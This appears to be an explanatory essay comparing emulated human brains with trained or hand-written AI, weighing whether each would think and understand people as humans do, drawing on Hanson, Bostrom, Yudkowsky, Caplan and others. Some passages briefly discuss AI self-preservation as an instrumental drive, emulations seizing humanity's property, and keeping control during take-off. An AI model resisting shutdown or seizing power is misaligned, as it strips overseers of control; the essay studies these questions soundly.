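# Would emulated human minds and programmed AIs think differently and understand people differently?

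## The claim and its terms

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular person's brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Writers also call such a copy an upload or an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Engineers made the AI systems now in use by writing rules by hand or by training the systems on data. The term "programmed AI" covers both kinds, and means any AI that isn't made by copying a brain.

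Since the 1990s, some forecasters have expected that an emulated human mind would think and deal with people much as a human does, while a programmed AI would think in ways unrelated to human intuition and social understanding. This account combines the views of the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others, who shared the outline but differed over how much to trust it.

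### Why forecasters care

If an emulation thinks like a person, psychology and economics already describe it, so forecasters can use them before the first emulation exists. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) applied this reasoning to a contract lawyer who exists as an upload. If someone offered to pay for a copy of her, she would plausibly agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and a lender might even advance the price of the copy's hardware. If a few such lawyers accepted, copying would continue until the wage for contract lawyers fell close to the lowest sum that any of them would take. The argument relies on familiar facts about people, who work for income and differ in how much hardship they will put up with, and does not require a theory of how brains produce thought.

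Hanson projected only as far as those facts apply. He found it "particularly hard to project" beyond the point when AI designed from scratch becomes affordable or engineers learn to modify brains substantially.

Some prediction would still be possible. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three grounds for predicting what a very capable digital mind will do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit that human's motives, though Bostrom warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Whatever its goal, it will probably find certain things useful, such as continuing to exist. Only the second ground depends on a human original. So if the second half of the claim is true, forecasters lose psychology and the parts of economics that assume human tastes, which leaves them much less to base predictions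 on.

### Copying, writing and training

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that later writers often return to, divides emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice. Software would trace every neuron through the images, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimate how each one acts. A simulator would then store the state of all these parts and update it from moment to moment, using rules for how each part responds to its inputs. The model also needs senses and something to act with, so Sandberg's definition in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) includes a virtual or real body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step, recording the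 activity of the living brain, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the cells behave.

No one yet knows how much detail the model needs. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that it would need to represent at least individual neurons and their firing, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says it needs at least the wiring diagram, certain non-neuron cells and hormone-like systems, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these.

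Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches its original. Sandberg and Bostrom graded it in levels. At one level, the emulation behaves more like the brain it copies than like any other brain. At another, it can fill a person's social role, and at the extreme, acquaintances could not tell its replies from the original's. They treated consciousness and personal identity as separate criteria, and the claim about thinking and dealing with people depends on neither.

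Hanson compared emulation to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the software. To write an AI by hand, designers must understand a mental skill well enough to spell it out as rules. To train one, engineers choose the general form of a network and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it scores well. The engineers don't need to understand the result, just as the makers of an emulation don't need to understand the brain. But the numbers come from data or reward, and the procedure doesn't require them to resemble anything in a brain.

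A language model is one kind of trained AI. Engineers collect a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given stretch of text. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the token that actually follows more probable, which formally means reducing the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations, on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. The first stage ties the model closely to human writing, but the later stages favour answers that the judges prefer or that pass the checks, whether or not a person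 would have produced them the same way.

A language model can therefore sound like a person without being a copy of one, and Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal way to state the difference. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))
O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f takes the system's current state to its next state, and g turns the state into outputs. A second system, with its own functions F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain is noisy and very likely chaotic, so no copy would follow it exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

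Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

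### Three meanings of "human-like"

Ask a calculator and a child for 7 + 5 and both answer 12. They are alike in output. The child counts on her fingers or remembers the sum from school, while the calculator combines two strings of binary digits, so they are unlike in process. They are unlike in motive as well: the child may want to please her teacher, or to get the lesson over with, and the calculator wants nothing. (For an AI, "wanting" something need mean no more than steadily acting so as to bring it about.)

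One correct answer doesn't show how it was produced, but mistakes show more. A child who loses count says 11 or 13 instead of 12, and she gets slower and less reliable as the numbers grow, while a working calculator doesn't miscount or get worse with larger numbers in this way.

The two halves of the claim cover all three meanings, and the second half could be true of an AI in one sense and false in another. A language model might give the same answers as people but reach them by steps that no person takes, and its motives may or may not resemble human ones.

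"Understanding people", or social understanding, means working out what others believe, want and feel, and using this to predict and deal with them. Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others is the part called theory of mind. How well an AI understands people is separate from how well people understand the AI. An AI might predict its users closely even if its own developers could not explain why it gave a particular reply. Hanson pointed out that people often detect deception from unconscious signs in a face, and that an emulation might have more direct conscious control of its face. It could then read others as well as before but be harder for them to read.

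### "Orthogonal" and the orthogonality thesis

One way to state the second half of the claim is that a programmed AI's thinking would be orthogonal to human intuition. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so moving along one makes no progress along the other, and by extension the word means "unrelated". This is weaker than "opposed" but much stronger than "different". Intuition would still be some guide to an AI whose thinking merely differed from ours, but if the two were unrelated, a person who guessed the AI's next move by asking what she would do in its place would do no better than chance.

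Bostrom's orthogonality thesis uses the same word for a different claim, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, explains that a final goal is one the agent fundamentally aims at, with its other goals serving as means. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed some exceptions. A very limited mind might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

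The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals real AIs are likely to have or how they will reason. It allows for a brilliant AI that reasons exactly as people do but cares only about paperclips, and for one that has kind human goals but reasons in a wholly alien way. Bostrom also argued that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human values, but that is a separate claim about an AI's motives, not how it reasons.

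### How the view took shape

Hanson based his 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy* on a guess that designing intelligence from scratch might prove so hard that people would learn to copy brains first. The warning about programmed AI came mainly from other work, such as Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he cautioned against reading human motives into minds of a different origin. In his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on Read the Sequences, he also argues that humans form a natural class because they share one brain architecture, while "AI" covers nearly everything else in a far larger space of possible minds.

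Anna Salamon compared emulations with AIs in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman that she gave some time after the 2008 roadmap. She called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", arguing that they would have our values. She also warned that emulated brains could quickly become inhuman once engineers start to edit them.

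Bostrom discussed the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts his considerations. It suggests that people might find emulations easier to understand than other AI, since they have long experience of human intelligence, and that emulations might inherit human motives. It adds that those motives might not last in a strange digital environment, and that humans can be untrustworthy and cruel, so a faithful copy might not behave well. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the longest treatment of the emulation side of the comparison. It spends more than 500 pages applying mainstream social and natural science to a society of emulations, including its cities and wages.

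Hanson's guess that emulations would come before human-level AI now looks wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, cites expert timelines that put human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and its author expects human-level AI well before then. Current AI learned largely from human writing, which the arguments about minds designed from scratch did not account for.

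### What would count as evidence

The first half of the claim is in one sense true by definition, because a model that does not behave like the brain it copies has failed as an emulation. It is not known whether a copy that people could actually build, with its errors and its new body and surroundings, would still think and deal with others as a human does. Simulations of small animal brains are evidence on this question if they reproduce behaviour that nobody fitted them to, and do so better as researchers add detail. People with injured or chemically altered brains are also evidence. If they mostly keep their way of thinking and of getting on with others, an imperfect copy might too. But if slight changes in brain chemistry can alter a personality, small errors in a model could do the same. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote that emulation would be impossible if finer events kept affecting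 the behaviour of the whole at every level of detail.

The second half of the claim can be tested more directly because programmed AIs exist. Evidence for it includes AIs that make mistakes no person would make, reach human answers by a different internal process, or pursue goals no human worker would care about. An AI would count against it if it made the same kinds of mistakes as people, in the same proportions, or if it kept track internally of what other people believe and used this to choose its words. Correct answers on a test of social understanding are weaker evidence against it, because the training text may have included the test or something much like it.

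Another way to test the claim is to ask people to put themselves in an AI's place and predict what it will do. If they do somewhat better than chance, the AI's thinking is not strictly unrelated to human intuition, though it may still be very different. Such a result would apply only to the systems tested. Even if a language model turned out to be human-like in every sense, the original claim could still be true of an AI that somebody wrote by hand, or trained on reward alone without any human text.

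## Arguments that a copied brain would think like a person

### The porting argument

The main argument for the first half of the claim comes from Hanson's 1994 article. It has five steps:

1. The brain consists of small units, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Each has a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect other units.
2. Researchers can find a "good enough" model of each kind of unit, meaning a rule that gives its next state from its present state and the signals it receives.
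3. They can take a particular brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections.
4. If a computer runs all the unit models together, starting from those states and connections, the whole will show the same general behaviour as the original brain, though not every detail of it.
5. The computer will therefore respond as that person would, even if nobody understands how the brain's larger organisation produces thought.

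Hanson compares copying a brain to porting software. In this comparison, the rules for the brain's small units correspond to the programming language, which the programmer does have to know.

Hanson thought that good-enough unit models must exist, even if they prove hard to find, because ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite, and brain states are stable against small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity might be important in the brain, but Hanson considered this "extremely unlikely".

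The argument depends most on the fourth step. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and far more synapses, so any model of it will contain a vast number of small errors. These will largely cancel out if they are independent, but they will add up if every unit of one kind has the same error. As an example of this second kind of failure, Hanson expected that most "proto-uploads", which get something like the hormonal control of emotions wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. He expected the same of an accurate copy with no connection to the world, though he thought crude fingers and eyes might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics.

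Sandberg and Bostrom listed the premises that emulation needs. A computer must be able to calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour. Researchers must understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them accurately, and have a machine that can run them all. The brain and some parts of the body must be enough to produce the right behaviour. The brain must also have what they called scale separation, a level of detail below which finer events don't matter for larger ones. Computers have it, so a program that emulates an old computer can track its bits and ignore the electric currents behind them. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large movements without simulating the small ones.

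No one knows whether the brain has such a level. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence a decision about what the senses had detected. Such an effect is a problem for any model coarser than the neuron, but less so for one that includes every neuron, as long as the finer events inside the cells average out.

If the premises hold, the copy gives the same answers as the original person because it goes through the same steps, and the same motives guide its choices. Hanson applied this reasoning to feelings, arguing that the copy must act as if it has them, whether or not it does, because the original would act that way.

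### Philosophers' doubts

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) asked whether a connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system, would be enough to reproduce someone's personality, character and intelligence. He set aside the familiar worry that thinking also depends on the body and its surroundings, arguing that if engineers could copy a whole brain, giving it senses, movement and objects to handle would be easy by comparison.

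Mandelbaum's more serious objection concerns functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its role in the mind. The view is plausible for beliefs, since a state could hardly be a belief if perception never caused it, it never served as a premise in reasoning, and it never combined with a motive to produce an action. Mandelbaum found the view much less plausible for motives, or for experiences such as seeing green. He also warned that if the brain's chemistry matters as well as its wiring, it is much less clear how to achieve emulation.

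We can predict an emulation's behaviour without settling whether the state that makes it work late counts as a "desire", as long as that state has the same effects as the original's. Consciousness matters here only if it changes what people do in a way that no computer can reproduce. The copy would then act differently from the original, and Sandberg and Bostrom's premise about calculation would be false. The point about chemistry is stronger, because a copy made from wiring alone might keep a lawyer's knowledge of contracts but lose her temperament. But Hanson's argument requires copying the internal state of every unit as well as its connections.

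Corry Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, accepted that a mind could arise from machinery other than a brain. He questioned whether engineers could build the lowest level and expect the rest to appear, as if they could reproduce a swarm of gnats by learning how one gnat behaves and running thousands of copies. To support this doubt, he cited Todd Feinberg's view that no layer of the brain stands above the others. When a man recognises his grandmother, for example, the neurons that carry the whole visual field, those that pick out lines and those that detect shapes must all work together with the cell that responds only to her. Shores argued that if Feinberg is right, the makers of an emulation would need to understand the higher levels in advance.

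The example doesn't support that conclusion. An emulation would contain all of these layers, connected as they are in the brain, and if the parts were accurate, they would work together in the model too. Shores would have a stronger case if the whole brain influenced its parts in a way that no description of the parts and their interactions could include. He discusses an analogy of this kind, in which the mind relates to the brain as a magnetic field does to its magnet. But physicists can calculate a magnet's field from the arrangement of its atoms. If a brain model left out such a field, its makers could add the missing interaction.

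Shores also argued that a replica of a particular person would develop differently from the original over time. This is very likely true, but it only slightly weakens the claim that a copied brain would think like a person. Identical twins also develop differently, and both still think like people. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation allows for this divergence. Shores also suggested that emulation might need analogue hardware and that the randomness of neurons might be too wild for a complete copy. He presented both as questions that attempts at emulation could help to settle.

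### Levels of success

How good a copy has to be depends on its purpose, as Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, now stresses. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished nine levels:

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the brain's objects of a certain size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
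| 2 | Brain database | A map that links the scan to the parts list, object by object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with much of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
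| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role and win acceptance in it, for example by doing every task of a normally human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a true continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data, and nothing runs until level 3. An emulation at level 4 would think and behave as humans do, though not necessarily like any particular person.

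Level 6a matters most for how emulations would deal with others, because it is the only level that depends on other people's reactions. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that success up to this level required no strong metaphysical assumptions. In his interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) used level 6a as his definition of emulation to set aside questions of consciousness.

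But Sandberg and Bostrom did not examine level 6a further. They considered it, like 6b and 6c, poorly understood and hard to test, and they were unsure how far success at levels 4 and 5 would guarantee it. The level is also less demanding than it sounds, because some roles require only a few of a person's traits. An emulation might draft contracts to everyone's satisfaction even if it had lost all the original person's affection for her children, and an AI that copies nobody might do the same job. Level 6a is much stronger evidence that the copy deals with people as she did at its upper limit, where people who know the original can't tell the two apart.

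### From one copy to a society

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson moved from single copies to a whole society of them. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, summarised the book's method in a 2016 review: people typically do X in situation Y, and emulations are copies of people, so emulations will typically do X in situation Y.

Cities are a good example. Economists explain them partly by what people gain from being near one another, and emulations that wanted to work together would gather for the same reason. They could meet in virtual reality without travelling, but Hanson pointed out in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that fast emulations would notice the delay when a signal has to cross a city. In optical fibre, a signal takes about 0.15 milliseconds to travel 30 kilometres. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, that is 0.15 seconds each way, enough to make conversation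 awkward. The technology would therefore limit how far apart emulations could comfortably be.

Hanson used research on work and innovation in the same way. Most past innovation came from many small improvements rather than a few large ones, so he expected the same among emulations. He also drew on dozens of articles about what makes workers productive. These inferences assume that emulations are enough like the people in those studies for the findings to apply.

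### Would employers copy "robot-like" people?

Caplan denied that emulations would be like ordinary people. Hanson expected that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would be copied, and Caplan asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, whom he called "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, findings about ordinary people would be a poor guide, and most of the detail in Hanson's book would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In a shorter assessment, Caplan concluded that emulations would differ only modestly from other AIs, and that it was silly to discuss their love lives or religion.

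Caplan (2016) wrote that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not either, and a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect. He added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening or torturing them.

Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replied that people have always varied in how long they work and how far they submit to others. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still use people today as a guide to understanding them. He thought the same method would work for emulations somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers. He thought the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people in the world, who are not motivated by threats of pain. He said that the most productive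 people he knew were nothing like robots and that he had found no research favouring robot-like workers, and he asked Caplan for some. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson wrote that Caplan had pointed him to the economics of slavery, but that he found no support for the claim there either. Hanson also noted that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

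The two men tried to measure how much depended on this disagreement. Caplan had guessed that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan chose pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, commented on 23 passages and lowered his figure to 80 per cent. Hanson set aside four passages as misreadings or non-answers and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Half of those 12 came from the single assumption that emulations would be robot-like, though the sample is small and neither man was a neutral judge.

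Caplan's objection relies on the porting argument, since copies of docile workers will be docile only if copies keep their originals' character. He and Hanson disagree about whose character employers would choose, and Hanson's 1994 article supports Caplan more than Hanson's later replies do. Hanson predicted there that as wages fell, the dominant values would soon be those of the few originals "with the most extreme values", who would work for the least. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. These people could have very unusual attitudes to leisure and hardship and still reason about others normally. Many jobs would require them to, because they involve persuading clients and getting on with colleagues.

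### Selecting one person in ten million

A calculation shows how much depends on the trait that employers select for. Suppose they copy only the top one in ten million people on some trait, which today means about 800 people in the world. If the trait follows the normal curve, the cut-off z is the point where

P(Z > z) = 0.0000001, so z ≈ 5.2 standard deviations above the mean.

If a second trait has a correlation r with the first, its expected value for a person at the cut-off is r × z. With a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.3 × 5.2 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations.

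Suppose the first trait is productivity and the second is docility, with a correlation of 0.3, chosen purely for illustration. A typical person at the cut-off would be more docile than about 94 per cent of people. That is a marked shift, but most of us know someone that docile. People at the cut-off would also vary in docility almost as much as people in general do, with a standard deviation √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 times the usual one. About one in twenty of them would be less docile than average.

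If employers selected for docility, it would shift by the full 5.2 standard deviations, and Caplan's word "robot-like" might be fair. If docility were unrelated to productivity, selecting for productivity would not change it, and if the most productive people tended to be stubborn, selecting for productivity would make emulations less docile than average. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the correlation between docility and productivity, for which neither man gave a figure.

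The normal curve is doubtful that far out. Psychologists usually fit it to samples of hundreds or thousands of people, which are very unlikely to include anyone five standard deviations from the mean. They also scale some tests, including IQ tests, so that the scores follow the curve. A normal curve is usually expected because many small, independent causes add up to produce the trait. The curve then fits well near the middle, but at the extremes one large cause, such as a rare mutation, can outweigh all the others. The logistic curve is similar in the middle but has fatter tails, and it puts the cut-off for one person in ten million at about 8.9 standard deviations. The correlation may also change at the extremes, because people may get there for unusual reasons. If employers copied only a few dozen people, the quirks of those individuals could matter more than any average.

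### Bostrom's doubts

Even an emulation of a well-chosen person may not be human-like, because the copy may be inaccurate or may change later. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises three supposed advantages of emulations over other AI that he examined, along with his doubts about them.

Bostrom answered the argument that people would find emulations easier to understand by saying that we know less about how modified emulations would behave, and that engineers can carefully design other AI to be understandable.

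Emulations might also inherit human values, but Bostrom thought this could require a more faithful copy than economically useful work would. He also doubted that human nature was a good model to copy. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, adds that having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires, and that an accurate copy of a selfish person will be selfish.

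The remaining supposed advantage of emulation is a slower take-off, meaning a more gradual rise from human-level machine intelligence to something far more powerful. This could give people more time to keep control. Bostrom found it unclear why emulations would slow the rise. A slow rise would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he thought was probably bad. Other AI might later overtake the emulations and bring a second upheaval, and emulation research might produce brain-inspired AI before any emulation.

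### Errors and edits

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says an emulation needs both fast rules for how neurons pass signals, over milliseconds to seconds, and slow rules for how experience changes the connections between neurons, over minutes to weeks. The author thinks researchers can probably get the fast rules right, but the slow ones are much less certain. An emulation without the slow rules could not learn or form new memories, and might behave plausibly for no more than seconds or minutes. If the slow rules were slightly wrong, the author would expect someone recognisably similar to the original but with altered learning, emotions and personality, as after long use of a drug. Wrong rules might also put the emulation into states that no living brain can enter, and human psychology would then be little help in predicting its behaviour.

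Employers would correct the errors that spoil an emulation's work but leave many that affect only what it wants. They would reject an emulation that raved, but they might not notice or care if its affections had faded while its work remained good.

Deliberate changes could have the same effect. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", meaning a program so tangled that it's hard to improve one part alone. Engineers could still try variations and copy whichever worked best. They could also save an emulation at peak productivity and restart it from that point whenever it began to feel differently. If they judge each variation only by its work, they may not find out what else has changed.

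The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander predicted, in passages quoted in Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em*, that such editing, along with drugs, would remove all thought beyond the task at hand, until emulations were "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied that human traits are often useful at work. A wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities, love and sex help people form relationships, and workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build connections. He thought it made more sense to adapt such traits than to remove them. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson answered that we know of no part of the brain whose removal would do this and leave the rest working.

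Hanson's reply is convincing for early emulations, whose makers would know little about how the brain is organised. It weakens as makers learn what each part does and which parts a given job doesn't require.

### Copies and speed

Copying an emulation doesn't change its brain, but it puts the emulation in a situation no human has been in. Hanson wondered which copies of a friend one should send Christmas cards to and, if one copy committed a crime, which copies should be punished. In *The Age of Em* he imagined "clans" of perhaps billions of copies of the same person, and suggested that members might feel like expatriates among other clans. Caplan replied in *Hanson's Predictions* that robot-like emulations would identify mainly with their owners' interests.

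There is little human evidence to settle this. In 1994 Hanson pointed to identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. He inferred that an emulation with a million copies would try even harder to be different, which is a large extrapolation from pairs of twins. He also expected attitudes to death to change. A copy that ran out of money and lost its hardware would lose only its experiences since the last copying, and some emulations might regard this as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Those emulations would take more profitable risks and make more copies, so their attitude would spread. Emulations could come to feel very differently about death from most people even if they were copied accurately and never edited.

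Running at high speed would interfere with social life more directly. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-second remark would last 50 subjective minutes, and a fifth-of-a-second pause between speakers would last more than three. The emulation might understand people as well as its original did, but tones of voice and changes of expression would reach it too slowly for it to read them in the normal way. A colleague who went home for 16 hours would be gone for nearly two subjective years. The emulation could slow down to talk to people, or keep company with others running at its own speed. Otherwise it would be isolated, and isolation harms people.

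Caplan saw a danger in this difference in speed if emulations turned out to be human-like. They would live through thousands of years in one human year, long enough to develop their own identity and social ties. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 per cent. That figure implies about 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope that humans would keep their wealth, and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

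Early emulations might be much slower than this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a rough estimate, made with the help of the language model Claude, of at most about five times human speed with current connections between processors. The processors have to synchronise after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At ten times human speed, this leaves 10 microseconds for each step, but the calculations alone take about 11. At five times human speed, a three-second remark would seem to the emulation to last 15 seconds, which would make conversation tedious but possible. Current simulations are slower still. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran at about 1/120 of real time. An emulation running at that rate would take six minutes to hear a three-second remark, so the person talking to it would have to wait.

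## Arguments that a programmed AI would think unlike a person

Even a poor emulation starts as a copy of a person, but a programmed AI does not. Forecasters who expected programmed AIs to think in alien ways argued mostly from this difference, and they had no working examples to check their reasoning against. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others chose to begin this work in the early 2000s, before any AI needed controlling, because they feared it might be too late once one did.

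### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky argued that humans share one brain architecture because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much in their basic design. AIs need not share an architecture, and he suggested that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which both use the same molecular machine to supply their cells with energy. He concluded that nobody can say what "AIs" in general will do.

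*Mind design space is wide*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2 to the power of a billion possible minds, a number with about 300 million digits. Each possible mind is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind has some property to be true. This is good reason to doubt that all intelligent machines must be kind, or that none could be indifferent to its own survival. Yudkowsky thought people believe such things because they imagine themselves in the machine's place, notice what they would do, and mistake this for a fact about minds in general.

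But the same count also gives a reason to doubt that all AIs will think unlike people. An accurate emulation is a program, so if one is possible, at least one program would think like a person. The count doesn't rule out engineers developing a similar program another way.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argued that the number of possible minds is infinite. Changing a mind's favourite number from N to N + 1 makes a new mind, and this can be repeated for ever. He gave a similar proof in which one mind pauses for a nanosecond after every step of its thinking, the next for two nanoseconds, and so on. Both proofs assume that a single fact or a tiny delay is enough to make two minds different. The number of possible minds is therefore little evidence of how strange they are, since two minds that differ only in their favourite number would get on with people equally well.

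### How engineers pick a mind

To get from "there are very many possible minds" to "the AI we build will be far from us", we need a further premise about how engineers choose. Let H be the set of minds that think more or less as people do, and let π(m) be the probability that engineers end up building mind m. Then:

P(the AI thinks like a person) = Σ π(m), summed over every m in H

If π is the same for every mind, a tiny H means a tiny probability. If engineers are drawn towards H for some reason, the probability can be large however small H is. And if Yampolskiy is right that there are infinitely many minds, π can't be the same for all of them, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, made a related point in an imaginary dialogue. When his opponent talks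 about picking a random mind, he asks how one would do that, since minds "don't just appear out of nowhere". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

Books are an example. The number of ways to fill a page with 2,000 letters and spaces has more than 2,800 digits, and almost all of them are gibberish. Yet nearly every page in a library makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. Yampolskiy himself wrote that the minds engineers design are only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Human minds are also a tiny part of it, and we can't tell from the size of the whole space how far apart the two parts are.

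In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that most AIs would probably be "extremely alien" (quoted in Milan, *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*). He expected them to have a different architecture from biological minds and different strengths and weaknesses. He also thought that love, hate and pride are complicated products of evolution, which would take "deliberate expensive effort" to recreate in a machine. This argument about effort is convincing for hand-written AI. A programmer who wants a machine to play chess has to write a procedure for choosing moves, but she has no reason to write the further code it would need to take pride in winning.

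Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" in trained AI assistants, and that its staff wouldn't know how to train one without it. This is one company's account of its own products, and it concerns only behaviour. If the account is right, though, Bostrom's premise fails for the kind of AI that most people now use, because displays of human sentiment appear without engineers trying to produce them, and removing them would take work.

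A programmed AI might also think differently because its body and surroundings differ from ours. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that an agent's mind depends on its affordances, the things its environment allows it to perceive and do. A generally intelligent AI would have very different affordances from ours, so he expects that we would usually share no framework for agreeing on values with it, just as we share none with other animals. This is plausible for an AI that runs a chemical plant through thousands of sensors, but less so for one that has learned about the world only from human writing.

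Minai nevertheless expects every generally intelligent agent to have drives that start from self-preservation, as animals do. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, thought otherwise. Humans see themselves as sharply separate from the world, which makes them fear their own extinction. Shanahan expected an AI built on the human blueprint to inherit this limitation, while an AI without our biological heritage might escape it. The two views are still fairly close because, as Bostrom pointed out, continuing to exist is useful for almost any goal, so an AI might avoid destruction without fearing it, simply to finish its work.

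### Aircraft and birds

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler pointed out that engineers usually take from nature only the knowledge that something can be done. Nobody learned to fly by scanning a bird, submarines don't closely resemble fish, and water filters aren't copies of kidneys. He thought it would be very strange if machine intelligence were an exception. He also argued that the organisations best placed to pay for intelligent machines, such as search companies and hedge funds, want something enormous with superhuman abilities and have little use for a human-sized worker. Nor, in his view, would anyone buy a cleaning robot with ambitions beyond its job.

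Tyler's examples are about process. An aircraft flies, as a bird does, but by other means. How far engineers can depart from the natural model depends on the job. Passengers don't care whether an aircraft resembles a bird, but a hunter's decoy has to resemble a duck because ducks will judge it. Much of what people want from AI is like the decoy, because other people have to find its conversation natural or accept the contract it drafts. But a decoy is still painted wood, and resembles a duck only in the ways ducks notice.

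### What training on human text changes

Tyler noticed that an AI could learn quickly if its training data were on the internet, but he treated this only as a way to save time. Training on such data also changes which minds engineers are likely to arrive at. Developers of a language model keep the adjustments that improve its predictions of human writing, so they steer towards networks whose output matches people's.

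A short derivation shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. Take some stretch of text, and let p(w) be the proportion of human writers who would continue it with the word w. Let q(w) be the probability that the model gives to the same word. The average loss, in bits, is:

L = −Σ p(w) log₂ q(w)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

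The left-hand part is the entropy of the human text, which measures how unpredictable the writers are and does not depend on the model. The right-hand part is the divergence between the human and model distributions. It is zero if the model gives every word the same probability that the writers do, and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the best possible model is the one that matches the writers' probabilities.

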